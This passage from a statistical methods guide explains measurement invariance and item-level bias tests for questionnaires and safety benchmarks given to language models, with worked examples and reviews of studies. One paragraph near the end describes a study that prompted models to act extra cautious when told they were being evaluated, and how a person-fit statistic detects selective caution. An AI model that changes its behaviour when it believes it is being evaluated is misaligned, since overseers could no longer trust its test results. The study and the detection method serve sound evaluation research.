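The researcher first prepares a version of every item for every context. The simplest method is to put the same question inside a different task, but some items need rewriting. "Declines to invent a source" makes sense when a model is writing an article, but in a coding job the nearest equivalent may be declining to invent a function that a software library doesn't have. The researcher has to judge whether the two versions measure the same thing, because the analysis can't separate the effect of a clumsy rewrite from a real effect of the task. Writing two or three versions for each context helps, since if results differ between versions within one context, the wording is the likely cause. The response format should also stay the same across contexts, or a difference in format will show up as a difference in intercepts.

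The researcher then has to give the trait a unit, because nobody observes honesty directly. Doubling every trait value and halving every loading would leave the model's predicted answers unchanged. One convention sets the trait's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in a reference context. Another sets the loading of one item, called the marker, to 1 in every context.

The choice of marker can mislead researchers about which items changed. In the four-item honesty scale used earlier, the loadings were 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 in context A, and only the first fell, to 0.6, in context B. If the first item is the marker, its loading is fixed at 1 in both contexts, so the other three appear to rise in B, to about 1.33, 1.50 and 1.17, although they haven't changed. The choice of marker doesn't alter the result of the overall test of whether all four loadings match, but it affects which items appear to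 differ.

### Three factor models and their degrees of freedom

The configural model gives each context its own loadings, intercepts and residual variances. The metric model makes the loadings equal across contexts, and the scalar model makes the intercepts equal as well. The increase in degrees of freedom at each step shows how much that step tests. A model's degrees of freedom are the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of parameters it estimates.

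If different respondents answer in each context, four items give 14 statistics per context (four means, four variances and six covariances), or 28 in total. The table shows how many quantities are estimated, with the trait's mean set to 0 and its variance to 1 in context A.

| Estimated quantities | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Intercepts | 8 | 8 | 4 |
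| Residual variances | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Trait variance in B | set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trait mean in B | set to 0 | set to 0 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| Degrees of freedom (28 − total) | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Setting the loadings equal removes four parameters, but it also puts the trait on the same unit in both contexts, so the researcher can estimate the trait's variance in B instead of setting it to 1. The step therefore gains three degrees of freedom. Setting the intercepts equal also gains three, because the researcher can then estimate the trait's mean in B. Forgetting to free the variance and mean is a serious mistake, because the invariance test would then also require models to be equally honest on average, and equally varied in their honesty, in both contexts.

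With three items, each context would supply nine statistics (means, variances and covariances) to estimate nine parameters. The configural model would have no degrees of freedom, so its fit could not be tested. The revised Schwartz questionnaire has three items for each value. A researcher who analyses one of its values alone can therefore test whether loadings and intercepts are equal across contexts, but not whether a single trait explains the answers.

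### When the same models answer in both contexts

The count above assumes two independent sets of respondents. If the same 50 models answer in coding and in chat, the researcher fits one joint factor model to eight variables, with one honesty factor for each context. The two factors are allowed to correlate, as are the two residuals of each repeated item, because a model's honesty and its unusual readings of an item can both carry over between contexts. Without these four residual correlations, the overlap between repeated items would distort other estimates, for example by inflating the correlation between the two factors.

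Eight variables supply more facts than two separate sets of four, because the covariances between contexts now count too:

8 means + 8 variances + 28 covariances = 44

The configural model estimates

8 loadings + 8 intercepts + 8 residual variances + 1 factor correlation + 4 residual covariances = 29

This leaves 15 degrees of freedom. Constraining the loadings to be equal again removes four parameters and frees one, which raises the total to 18. Constraining the intercepts does the same and raises it to 21. Each step therefore tests three differences, as it did with independent groups. There are 11 more degrees of freedom than with independent groups because the factor model has to reproduce the 16 covariances between contexts with only five parameters.

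### How much worse is too much worse?

The chi-square statistic measures the gap between the means and covariances in the data and those the factor model implies. Adding constraints to the model never lowers its chi-square. If the added constraints are true, the increase follows a known distribution whose average equals the number of degrees of freedom gained. For a step that gains three degrees of freedom, true constraints would produce an increase above 7.81 only 5% of the time, so a researcher testing at the usual 5% level rejects invariance above that value.

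This test depends heavily on sample size. Suppose 50 models answer in each context and a shift in one intercept raises the expected increase in chi-square from 3 to 6. The scale usually still passes. With 500 models per context, the same shift raises the expected increase from 3 to 33, and the scale almost always fails. Researchers therefore also use indices intended to measure the size of the misfit. The two most common are based on the amount by which chi-square exceeds its degrees of freedom.

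The comparative fit index (CFI) compares this excess with that of a baseline model, marked 0 here, in which the items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

A value of 1 is the best possible. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the excess over the degrees of freedom and the respondents. For G groups with N respondents in total,

RMSEA = √[G(χ² − df) / (df × N)]

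Lower values are better, and both formulas treat a negative excess as zero. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the factor model implies, so lower values are better here too. By a common standard, a single factor model fits acceptably if its CFI is at least .90, and preferably .95, and its RMSEA and SRMR are no higher than .08.

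Invariance tests rely mainly on changes in these indices. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) compared 20 fit indices in a two-group simulation. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two less familiar indices, because it did not depend on sample size or the complexity of the factor model. Their work is the usual source for the rule that a step fails if CFI drops by more than .01. Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, recommended cut-offs for other indices as well as CFI. *Measurement invariance of the satisfaction with leisure satisfaction scale* reports Chen's cut-offs for samples above 300 as a drop of .010 in CFI, a rise of .015 in RMSEA and a rise of .030 in SRMR. Chen also found that SRMR is more sensitive to unequal loadings than to unequal intercepts, whereas CFI and RMSEA are equally sensitive to both.

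Few studies of language models have 300 independent respondents, and fit indices can be erratic with fewer. With 50 models in each of two contexts, a configural chi-square of 7 on 4 degrees of freedom gives an RMSEA of .12, well above the usual limit, although chance alone would produce a chi-square that high about 14% of the time. If chi-square then rises by 3 at the metric step, which is the average rise when the loadings are equal, RMSEA falls to .09. That change is twice the cut-off, but it is not evidence that the loadings differ. A researcher with a small sample can set a better limit by simulating many datasets of the same size from an invariant factor model and recording how much the indices change by chance.

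The .01 rule is also lenient by some standards. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated non-invariant data and found that a change in CFI of .002 worked well as a general limit. A drop of .005 would therefore pass the .01 rule but fail the .002 rule. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that studies reporting alternative fit indices such as CFI tended to report higher levels of invariance. This is a good reason to set the criterion before seeing the data, although it doesn't prove that researchers choose the more lenient index.

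Rutkowski and Svetina simulated a large international survey and concluded that many of the usual criteria are unsuitable or need adjusting when there are many groups with varied sample sizes. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, a study of a depression questionnaire, notes that the few simulations behind the cut-offs it considered had examined no more than two groups. Comparing two task contexts at a time therefore stays closer to the conditions that the .01 rule came from.

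### Two ways to pass without being invariant

Chen also found that when the unequal items all differ in the same direction, the change in fit does not grow steadily with the number of unequal items. For example, suppose four items have equal loadings and residual variances, and some of their intercepts are 0.8 lower in B. The scalar model can account for the average drop by lowering B's estimated trait mean, so only the differences between items count as misfit.

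| Items whose intercept falls by 0.8 | Average fall, attributed to the trait | Remaining misfit (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The error in the estimated trait mean is largest when the test detects nothing. This would happen if companion chat made models soften all four answers equally. A task's effect is easier to detect when it shifts items in opposite directions.

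A scale can also pass when its configural model fits poorly. *Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue* tested an anger measure on 3,475 people at two times. CFI went from .854 to .853 to .850, so both steps easily met the .01 rule. But the configural model had an RMSEA of .206, more than twice the usual limit. The small changes show only that requiring equal loadings and intercepts barely worsened the fit of a factor model that already described the answers poorly. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers have long tested the configural model inadequately and that this makes many published invariance results deficient. Researchers have even less reason to skip checking the configural model's fit with language models, where human factor structures have already failed to appear.

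### Thresholds for ordered answers

The procedure so far treats a rating from 1 to 6 as a point on a continuous scale. To treat ratings as ordered categories instead, the factor model assumes a hidden continuous response x* behind each answer, divided into ranges by cut points called thresholds. An AI model answers 6 if x* lies above the top threshold, 5 if it lies between the top two, and so on. A six-point item has five thresholds, which replace the single intercept.

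Thresholds can capture changes that an intercept would obscure. Suppose x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both contexts, but the threshold between 5 and 6 is 1.0 in coding and 1.5 in chat. About 16% of models would then give the top rating in coding but only 7% in chat, even though the trait and the other four thresholds are the same. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls threshold invariance the usual standard for language-model answers and says that comparisons between groups are uninterpretable without it.

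Researchers differ in the order of the steps. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, tested loadings and then thresholds on a four-item scale about the qualities people value in children. Black and White Americans used the response categories differently. Allowing for this reduced the estimated gap in authoritarianism between the two groups but did not remove it. *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18 (BSI-18)* instead constrained thresholds first, then loadings, then the intercepts of the hidden responses. This order makes sense because the hidden response x* has no unit of its own, and equal thresholds help give it the same unit in every group before loadings are compared.

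Language models often leave part of a rating scale unused. If no model answers 1 or 2 on an item in companion chat, the researcher cannot estimate the item's lowest thresholds in that context. The researcher can merge the lowest categories in both contexts, which loses some detail, or report that the item cannot be used to compare the contexts.

### A worked table from simulated respondents

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran the full sequence on answers from a language model. They told GPT-4o-mini to impersonate British people of a given age and gender and to fill in a 25-item questionnaire about competence with information technology. They used three differently worded prompts for each simulated person and averaged the answers. The sample had 153 simulated men and 178 simulated women, and the factor model had six factors. These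 were the results when they compared the two genders:

| Step | χ² | df | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,114.49 | 520 | .954 | |
| Metric | 1,151.36 | 539 | .953 | −.001 |
| Scalar | 1,423.97 | 558 | .932 | −.021 |
| Strict | 1,455.27 | 583 | .931 | −.001 |

The change in degrees of freedom shows what each step did. Making the loadings equal removes 25 parameters but frees the variances of six factors, so the model gains 19 degrees of freedom. Making the intercepts equal also removes 25 parameters and frees six, for another 19. Making the residual variances equal removes 25 and frees none, so the gain is 25.

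The configural model has a good CFI, but its RMSEA of .083 is slightly above the researchers' limit of .080. The loadings pass easily on CFI, but the intercepts fail because CFI drops by .021, twice what their rule allowed. The small change at the strict step doesn't alter this, since it is measured against a scalar model that had already failed. Cipriani and colleagues still counted their hypothesis of gender invariance as supported, and their abstract reports full gender invariance in the simulated data. By their stated cut-off, the table supports only metric invariance, so the average scores of simulated men and women on this questionnaire are not comparable.

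The conclusion from this table depends on the criterion: one step fails by CFI, both would probably fail by chi-square, and neither fails by RMSEA. Subtracting the chi-squares gives an increase of about 37 on 19 degrees of freedom at the metric step, enough to reject equal loadings at the 1% level. This is approximate, because the published values are scaled for non-normal answers and an exact test needs a correction. RMSEA, calculated from the chi-squares with the formula above, rises from about .083 to .097 between the metric and scalar steps. That increase of .014 is just within the limit of .015.

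This design is close to a test across task contexts. Cipriani and colleagues treated one language model, GPT-4o-mini, as two groups by giving it two sets of prompts that differed in the stated gender. A researcher could vary the task instead. But the factors in this study describe the characters the model played rather than its own conduct.

They also compared the simulated respondents with real ones in four studies. CFI changed as follows:

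| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | .894 | .853 | .762 | .000 |
| Competence with technology | .953 | .937 | .906 | .819 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | .980 | .972 | .961 | .000 |
| Anxiety about AI | .962 | .956 | .949 | .390 |

The last two questionnaires did best, with equal loadings and approximately equal intercepts. The researchers had built both by selecting items based on simulated answers, and had taken the first two from earlier work with people. Strict invariance failed every time. It was unlikely to hold because averaging over three prompts reduces the noise in each simulated answer but not in the human answers.

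### A test with language models as the groups

Chen, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, come closer to measuring the values that models themselves express. They gave ten language models questionnaires on privacy concern, readiness to help others and acceptance of data sharing for public health. Each model answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They treated each model as a group and each run as a respondent.

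The factor model could not be estimated for GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1. The researchers attribute this to answers that were nearly constant or almost perfectly correlated. For the other eight models they report the following sequence:

| Step | χ² | df | Scaled increase in χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 86.6 | 72 | |
| Metric | 275.9 | 86 | 115.9 |
| Scalar | 1,369.8 | 121 | 875.1 |

The configural model fits well, with a CFI of .997 and an RMSEA of .043. The metric and scalar steps both fail decisively. RMSEA, calculated from these chi-squares, rises from about .04 to .15 at the metric step, roughly seven times the increase that the usual cut-off allows, so the failure is not only due to the test's sensitivity with 800 runs. Chen, Yu and Hu therefore claim only configural invariance and avoid conclusions that need equal loadings. Their results also mean that differences in average privacy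 scores, such as that between GPT-4 Turbo (6.32) and Amazon's Titan (5.13) on a seven-point scale, may not reflect differences in privacy concern.

Of the three questionnaires, the metric test covers only the one on privacy concern, which is the only latent trait in this factor model. Its three indicators are averages of three or four questions each. Equating three loadings across eight groups gives (3 − 1) × 7 = 14 degrees of freedom, which matches the gain at the metric step. Readiness to help enters as a single score, so the analysis doesn't show whether its 16 items work the same way in different AI models. The scalar step gains 35 degrees of freedom, which implies that the researchers also equated the intercepts of the three data-sharing scores. Some of the large failure at the scalar step could therefore come from real differences in how willing the AI models are to share data.

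Even the configural result is doubtful for some of the eight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a standardised loading of 1.017, which is impossible for an indicator of a single factor because the factor would explain more than 100% of the indicator's variance. GPT-4o-mini's three loadings are all at least .995, so its three privacy scores are almost interchangeable.

Chen, Yu and Hu varied the order of the questionnaires but did not compare task contexts. In GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, asking about data sharing first substantially changed how well privacy concern and readiness to help predicted data sharing. The researchers did not repeat the invariance sequence for the different orders. Running it on each language model separately, with the orders as groups, would have tested whether earlier questions change how the privacy scale works.

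### Comparing the loadings of digital twins and people

Zhang and Ma used a network method to test loadings in their digital twins. The method links related items, groups them into communities and calculates each item's network loading, or standardised contribution to its community. Finding the same communities in two groups corresponds to configural invariance, and equal network loadings correspond to metric invariance.

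On the first of the two personality questionnaires, Gemma 4 31B's twins had the five expected communities at every level of profile information, while Qwen 3.5 Plus's twins fully matched the human communities at only one level. Across the language models, including Gemma, the twins' loadings differed from the human ones and were often stronger, most persistently for items on neuroticism and openness. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half of the items had significantly different loadings, but the human answers did not form five clean communities, so the twins had a less distinct structure to match.

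Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared loadings differently, using Tucker's congruence coefficient for simulated and real Lithuanian employees. Their results show why a high coefficient needs a baseline. On a work-performance questionnaire, the average was .83, against .37 for random matches, which is good evidence of a shared structure. On a work-engagement questionnaire, the average was slightly higher, at .86, but random matches reached .76. The coefficient can also stay high when a single item's loading changes. In the four-item honesty scale, where only the first loading fell from 1.0 to 0.6, congruence between the two contexts would be .98, above the usual standard of .95, even though the scale lacks metric invariance.

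Neither comparison included intercepts, so neither could show whether average scores are comparable. The most relevant of these results for task contexts comes from Zhang and Ma's comparison of twins with other twins on the second questionnaire. Loadings differed less between prompts with similar amounts of information, and the differences appeared mainly when a prompt contained little more than demographic details or answers to a memory task. The items' loadings therefore depended partly on the rest of the prompt, even though the questions stayed the same.

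## How does item-level analysis find the questions that behave differently?

A failed test of equal loadings or intercepts shows that the scale works differently in two contexts, but not which items cause the difference. Item-level analysis examines the items one at a time. Most of its methods come from educational testing, where an answer is either right or wrong, so they suit AI benchmarks that put each answer into one of two categories, such as refused or complied.

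The statistical basis is item response theory. For an item with two possible scores, the two-parameter logistic model is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability of the answer that counts towards the trait, such as the honest one. θ (theta) is the latent trait, written η in factor models. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The difficulty b is the trait level at which P is 50%, and the discrimination a is how steeply P rises around that point. A "difficult" honesty item is one that only very honest models tend to answer honestly, even if it is easy to understand.

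Taking the logarithm of the odds gives a straight line that resembles the factor model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = aθ − ab

The discrimination a corresponds to the loading, and −ab corresponds to the intercept.

### Two ways an item can differ

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents with the same trait level answer it differently depending on the context. The DIF is uniform if only the item's difficulty (b) differs between contexts, which corresponds to unequal intercepts in a factor model. It is non-uniform if the item's discrimination (a) differs, which corresponds to unequal loadings.

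Suppose an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0 in coding. The table shows the probability of an honest answer in coding and in companion chat, first if b rises to 0.6 in chat and then if a falls to 0.5.

| Trait level θ | Coding | Chat: b rises to 0.6 | Chat: a falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 8% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| +1 | 82% | 65% | 62% |

When b rises from 0 in coding to 0.6 in chat, the probability that a model at θ = 0 answers honestly falls from 50% to about 29%. At every trait level, the odds of an honest answer are e^(1.5 × 0.6), or about 2.5, times as high in coding as in chat. The gap in probability varies with trait level, as Wallin and Huang (2026) point out for uniform DIF in general in *Differential Item Functioning*. At θ = 3, the same rise in b lowers the probability only from 98.9% to 97.3%, so DIF is hard to detect on items that nearly every model passes.

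When a falls, the less honest model looks more honest in chat and the more honest model looks less honest. These shifts cancel when averaged over the three trait levels in the table, so the item seems not to have changed.

For ratings, the graded response model uses thresholds like those in the factor model for ordered answers. It applies the two-parameter formula to each step of the scale:

P(rating of r or higher) = σ(a(θ − b_r))

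A six-point item has five thresholds, b₂ to b₆, and a single discrimination, a. The probability of a rating of exactly 4 is the probability of 4 or higher minus the probability of 5 or higher. With a = 1.5 and thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a model at θ = 0 has an expected rating of 3.50. If all five thresholds rise by 0.6, the expected rating falls to 2.93. If only the top threshold rises by 0.6, it falls by 0.03, because a model at θ = 0 rarely gives a 6.

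### Comparing models with the same trait level

Models can answer an item honestly less often in chat than in coding even when the item has no DIF. Suppose that in both contexts, low-scoring models answer an item honestly 30% of the time and high-scoring models 80% of the time. If 20 of 100 models score low in coding and 60 of 100 score low in chat, the overall rate falls from 70% to 50%, although the item works the same way in both. Researchers call this difference in the trait itself "impact". Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, describe the need to separate impact from DIF as the need to "compare the comparable".

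The Mantel–Haenszel test does this by matching respondents on their total score. The researcher sorts the models into groups with similar scores, compares the odds of an honest answer in the two contexts within each group, and then pools the results. Here are invented counts for 100 models tested in coding and another 100 tested in chat:

| Total score | Coding: honest / not | Chat: honest / not | Odds ratio |
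|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 / 21 | 4 / 26 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 20 / 20 | 12 / 28 | 2.3 |
| High | 24 / 6 | 19 / 11 | 2.3 |

The pooled odds ratio α is the ratio of two sums. For the first, the researcher multiplies the number of honest answers in coding by the number of other answers in chat within each score group, divides by the number of models in the group, and adds up the results to get 15.3. The second sum uses honest answers in chat and other answers in coding in the same calculation, and comes to 6.3. So α = 15.3 / 6.3, or about 2.4.

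Narrow score groups match models more closely but leave few models in each group. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) used ten groups, with an average of about 1,300 boys and 1,400 girls answering each school test item. With 100 language models per context and ten groups, each group would contain about ten models from each context. Researchers with small samples can pool neighbouring score levels, which is called "thick" matching in *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF* (Allen and Donoghue, 1992).

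A total score is also an imperfect substitute for the trait. It works best under the Rasch model, a simpler item response model in which every item has the same discrimination. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*, examined when the Mantel–Haenszel definition of DIF agrees with the one from item response theory. Under the Rasch model, if no item has DIF, the odds are guaranteed to match across contexts at every total score. Wallin and Huang note that this is no longer guaranteed when discriminations differ. The Mantel–Haenszel test can then flag an item without DIF just because models are less honest on average in one context.

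### Logistic regression and the likelihood-ratio test

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. With s for the matching score and g equal to 0 in coding and 1 in chat, the equation is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

The researcher first fits the equation with the score alone, then adds the context, and then adds the product of the two. The item has uniform DIF if only β₂ differs from zero, and non-uniform DIF if β₃ does. For the item in the first table, if s were the trait itself, the rise in b would give β₂ = −0.9, and the fall in a would give β₃ = −1. The Mantel–Haenszel test could miss the fall in a, because the odds ratio would be about 2.7 for models at θ = 1 and 0.37 for models at θ = −1, and these would largely cancel.

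The likelihood-ratio test uses an estimated trait instead of a total score. The researcher fits the item response model twice, once with the studied item's a and b equal in both contexts and once with them free to differ. The other items' parameters stay equal across contexts to keep the trait on one scale, but the trait's mean and variance can differ. Twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution if the item has no DIF. With two freed parameters, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

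Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*, applied this test to people's ratings. Users of a dating platform answered seven questions, in Russian or English, about AI agents that chat on a person's behalf. For each item in turn, the researchers let the English version have its own parameters. Two items failed, one about replying to someone else's agent (15.4 on 3 degrees of freedom) and one about letting two agents talk before the humans join (41.3 on 4). Each item's degrees of freedom are its number of thresholds plus one for its discrimination. Letting both items differ by language barely changed the other items' parameters, which suggests that these two had not distorted the rest. Only 232 people in the analysis used the English version, so the test could have missed smaller differences.

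### How large is the difference, and how many flags are false?

Statistical significance depends on sample size, so researchers also report the size of the DIF. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, converts the pooled odds ratio to its own scale:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α)

*A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the organisation's three categories. Category A, little or no DIF, contains items whose value is below 1 in size or not significantly different from zero. Category C, the largest DIF, requires a size of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1. Category B contains the rest. An odds ratio of 2.5 gives a value of about −2.1, which is well above category C's minimum size. The negative sign means that models in chat are less likely to give an honest answer than matched models in coding.

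Language-model samples may be too small to put even such an item in category C. In the invented data above, the value is −2.09 with a standard error of about 0.76. This value is significantly different from zero, but its absolute size is not significantly greater than 1, so the item falls into category B. With the same pattern of answers, reaching category C on a one-sided 5% test would take about 130 models in each context.

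For ratings, Maeda and Lu divide the difference in average rating between matched groups by the standard deviation of the ratings. They classify differential item functioning (DIF) as intermediate from 0.17 and large from 0.25. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in the total score, while several small shifts in the same direction add up, so the effect on the whole scale can be smaller or larger than the effects on single items.

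Testing many items produces false alarms. If none of 40 independent items has DIF, testing each at the 5% level flags two on average and has an 87% chance of flagging at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 here. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses more real DIF. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 40, and flags the item with that p-value and all items ranked before it.

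A fair item can still be flagged. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions. Total scores on this test match people mainly on algebra, so a fair geometry question can show DIF. Similarly, if an honesty scale consists mostly of items about invented sources, a single item about admitting mistakes could show DIF because the total score barely reflects that part of honesty. Deleting the item would reduce the scale's coverage of honesty without making the scale fairer.

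### Choosing and purifying anchor items

All of these methods test an item against other items that the researcher assumes work identically in every context. Item response models use a set of anchor items for this, while the Mantel–Haenszel test and logistic regression use the items in the matching score.

Wallin and Huang use five items with equal discriminations to show what a wrong anchor does. For respondents with the same trait level, the log-odds of the keyed answer are the same in both groups on items 1 to 3, but 0.6 higher in the second group on item 4 and 0.8 higher on item 5. If the researcher uses item 5 as the only anchor, item 5 appears to have no DIF, item 4 appears to shift by −0.2, and items 1 to 3 appear to shift by −0.8. The second group's average trait also appears 0.8 higher than it is. The model fits the data exactly as well as it would with a correct anchor.

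Purification is meant to remove such items from the anchor set. The researcher starts with all items as anchors, removes those that show DIF, and repeats the analysis until the set stops changing. The table shows this process for the same five items. For simplicity, the researcher in this example estimates the difference in the trait as the anchors' average shift and removes one item at a time.

| Item | True shift | All five as anchors | Item 5 removed | Items 4 and 5 removed |
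|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.8 |

Purification succeeds here because most of the items are sound. It would fail if items 3, 4 and 5 all shifted by 0.7 and only items 1 and 2 were sound. With all five as anchors, the sound items would appear to shift by −0.42 and the others by only 0.28. The researcher would remove items 1 and 2, keep the three faulty items as anchors, and conclude that the trait rose by 0.7 when it had not changed. A task that makes most honest answers easier could produce this pattern, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the answers alone.

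Researchers can avoid naming anchors in advance by choosing the difference in the trait that minimizes total DIF. When items have equal discriminations, this means using the median shift instead of the average. This method also fails when more than half of the items shift together. Comparisons between two items are safer because they don't depend on the choice of anchor. In Wallin and Huang's example, item 5 shifts by 0.8 more than item 1 whichever anchor the researcher uses, though this doesn't show which item is faulty.

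Adding anchor items makes the common scale more precise if they work the same way in every task context, but each added item might not. For value scales, it seems sensible to choose a few anchors before seeing the data, such as questions whose meaning the task could hardly affect, and then check whether the conclusions change with a different set.

### When the same models answer repeatedly

These tests usually calculate standard errors as if every row of data were independent. Suppose 50 models each answer an honesty item 20 times in each context. If two answers from the same model correlate at 0.5, the 1,000 answers per context are equivalent to only about 95 independent ones, by the effective sample size formula used earlier. The true standard error of an average is then about 3.2 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Matching on the trait doesn't solve this, because a model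 that interprets one item unusually is likely to do so in every run.

Pairing each model's answers across contexts makes the comparison more precise for single items, as it did earlier for average scores. Suppose 50 models each answer an item once per context, and 35 answer honestly in coding and 25 in chat. The difference is about 2.0 standard errors if we treat these as separate samples. McNemar's test uses only the models whose answers changed. If 12 models were honest only in coding and two only in chat, the difference is (12 − 2) / √(12 + 2), or about 2.7 standard errors.

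Shao and colleagues used such paired comparisons for questionnaires in Chinese and English. They matched answers by model, repetition and item, and used a McNemar-type test to check whether models gave usable answers more often in one language. They state that these analyses are not conventional DIF tests, because they don't adjust for a latent trait. Without that adjustment, many sound items would show a paired difference if models really were less honest in one language.

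A DIF test for repeated answers must both condition on the trait and use standard errors that allow for the repetition. The researcher can get such standard errors by resampling whole models, keeping each model's answers from both contexts together. If models from the same family behave alike, the researcher should resample whole families instead. Purification should also be repeated in every resample, because Wallin and Huang warn that confidence intervals are generally unreliable when computed as if anchors chosen from the data had been fixed in advance.

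### What safety benchmarks show about item estimates

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the two-parameter model to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, using 5,067 items on which the models' results varied. Depending on the benchmark, models were rewarded for refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless request that looked harmful, or telling the truth.

The researchers retained three factors in their factor analysis of the models' eight benchmark scores, and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for a single factor. However, a direct analysis of the items favoured two factors on one common criterion, and the researchers regard only the finding of "at least two" factors as robust. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). Models that refused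 more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Two models can have the same total safety score because one refuses nearly everything and the other refuses less but is more truthful. Matching them on that total would leave them different in strictness, which could make sound refusal items appear to have differential item functioning (DIF). Researchers testing safety items across task contexts should therefore match on strictness and truthfulness separately.

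Item discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the Mantel–Haenszel test's assumption of equal discriminations is unrealistic here. The discriminations were also hard to estimate. In the split-half test described earlier, the most discriminating items on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, kept 38% of their estimated discrimination from one half to the other without priors and 76% with priors. The halves differed only in which models they contained. A researcher who picked the most discriminating items in coding and then re-estimated them in chat could see a similar drop and mistake it for non-uniform DIF.

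Single answers are also noisy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per item at temperature zero. When they queried the same services again, the score changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where small differences in wording could push an answer past the scoring threshold. A test across contexts needs repeated answers within each context to measure this noise, and judges that are equally strict in both.

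The same study also tested something close to a change of context. The researchers used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every HarmBench item or only on some. Caution on every item raised the estimated trait, θ, by a median of 1.69 logits (log-odds units), while caution on some items raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The researchers also used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is at its estimated trait level. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with caution throughout. The statistic therefore detected a change in behaviour on certain items far more often than a change across all items, which looked much like a different trait level.

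DIF is hard to detect in items that nearly every model passes, and saturated benchmarks consist mostly of such items. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks with between 29 and 82 models each. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of items. The fitted trait still separated these 67 models, with values from 1.19 to 6.06, but the separation depended on the few items that some of them failed.

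### Do item parameters carry over between languages?

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard compared translated versions of two capability benchmarks. They tested 102 models on 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 multiple-choice knowledge questions in each of seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers fitted item response models separately for each language and compared the results.

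Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5 on both benchmarks. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.1. Noise explains only a little of this. When the researchers split the models into random halves within one language on the mathematics benchmark, the discriminations from the two halves correlated at about 0.61. A rough correction for that noise raises the correlation between languages only to about 0.14. If value items behaved like this across tasks, metric invariance would fail, and even differences between models would not be comparable across tasks. But these benchmarks test ability, and translation changes an item's wording as well as its setting.

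The study includes a DIF analysis, but in an appendix Dhar and colleagues argue against the method. They say classical DIF requires groups matched on latent ability, which they call "ill-defined" here because language itself affects how well models perform. This objection doesn't hold as stated. DIF methods condition on the trait so that the groups can differ in average ability. If every model is worse at mathematics in Swahili, a strong model working in Swahili may match a weaker one working in English. The test then compares those two on each item, without requiring any model to have the same ability in both languages.

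Matching works only if the items measure the same ability in both languages and the anchor items don't themselves shift between languages. If Swahili made every problem harder by the same amount, this would look like a loss of ability, just as an equal downward shift in every honesty item would look like a loss of honesty.

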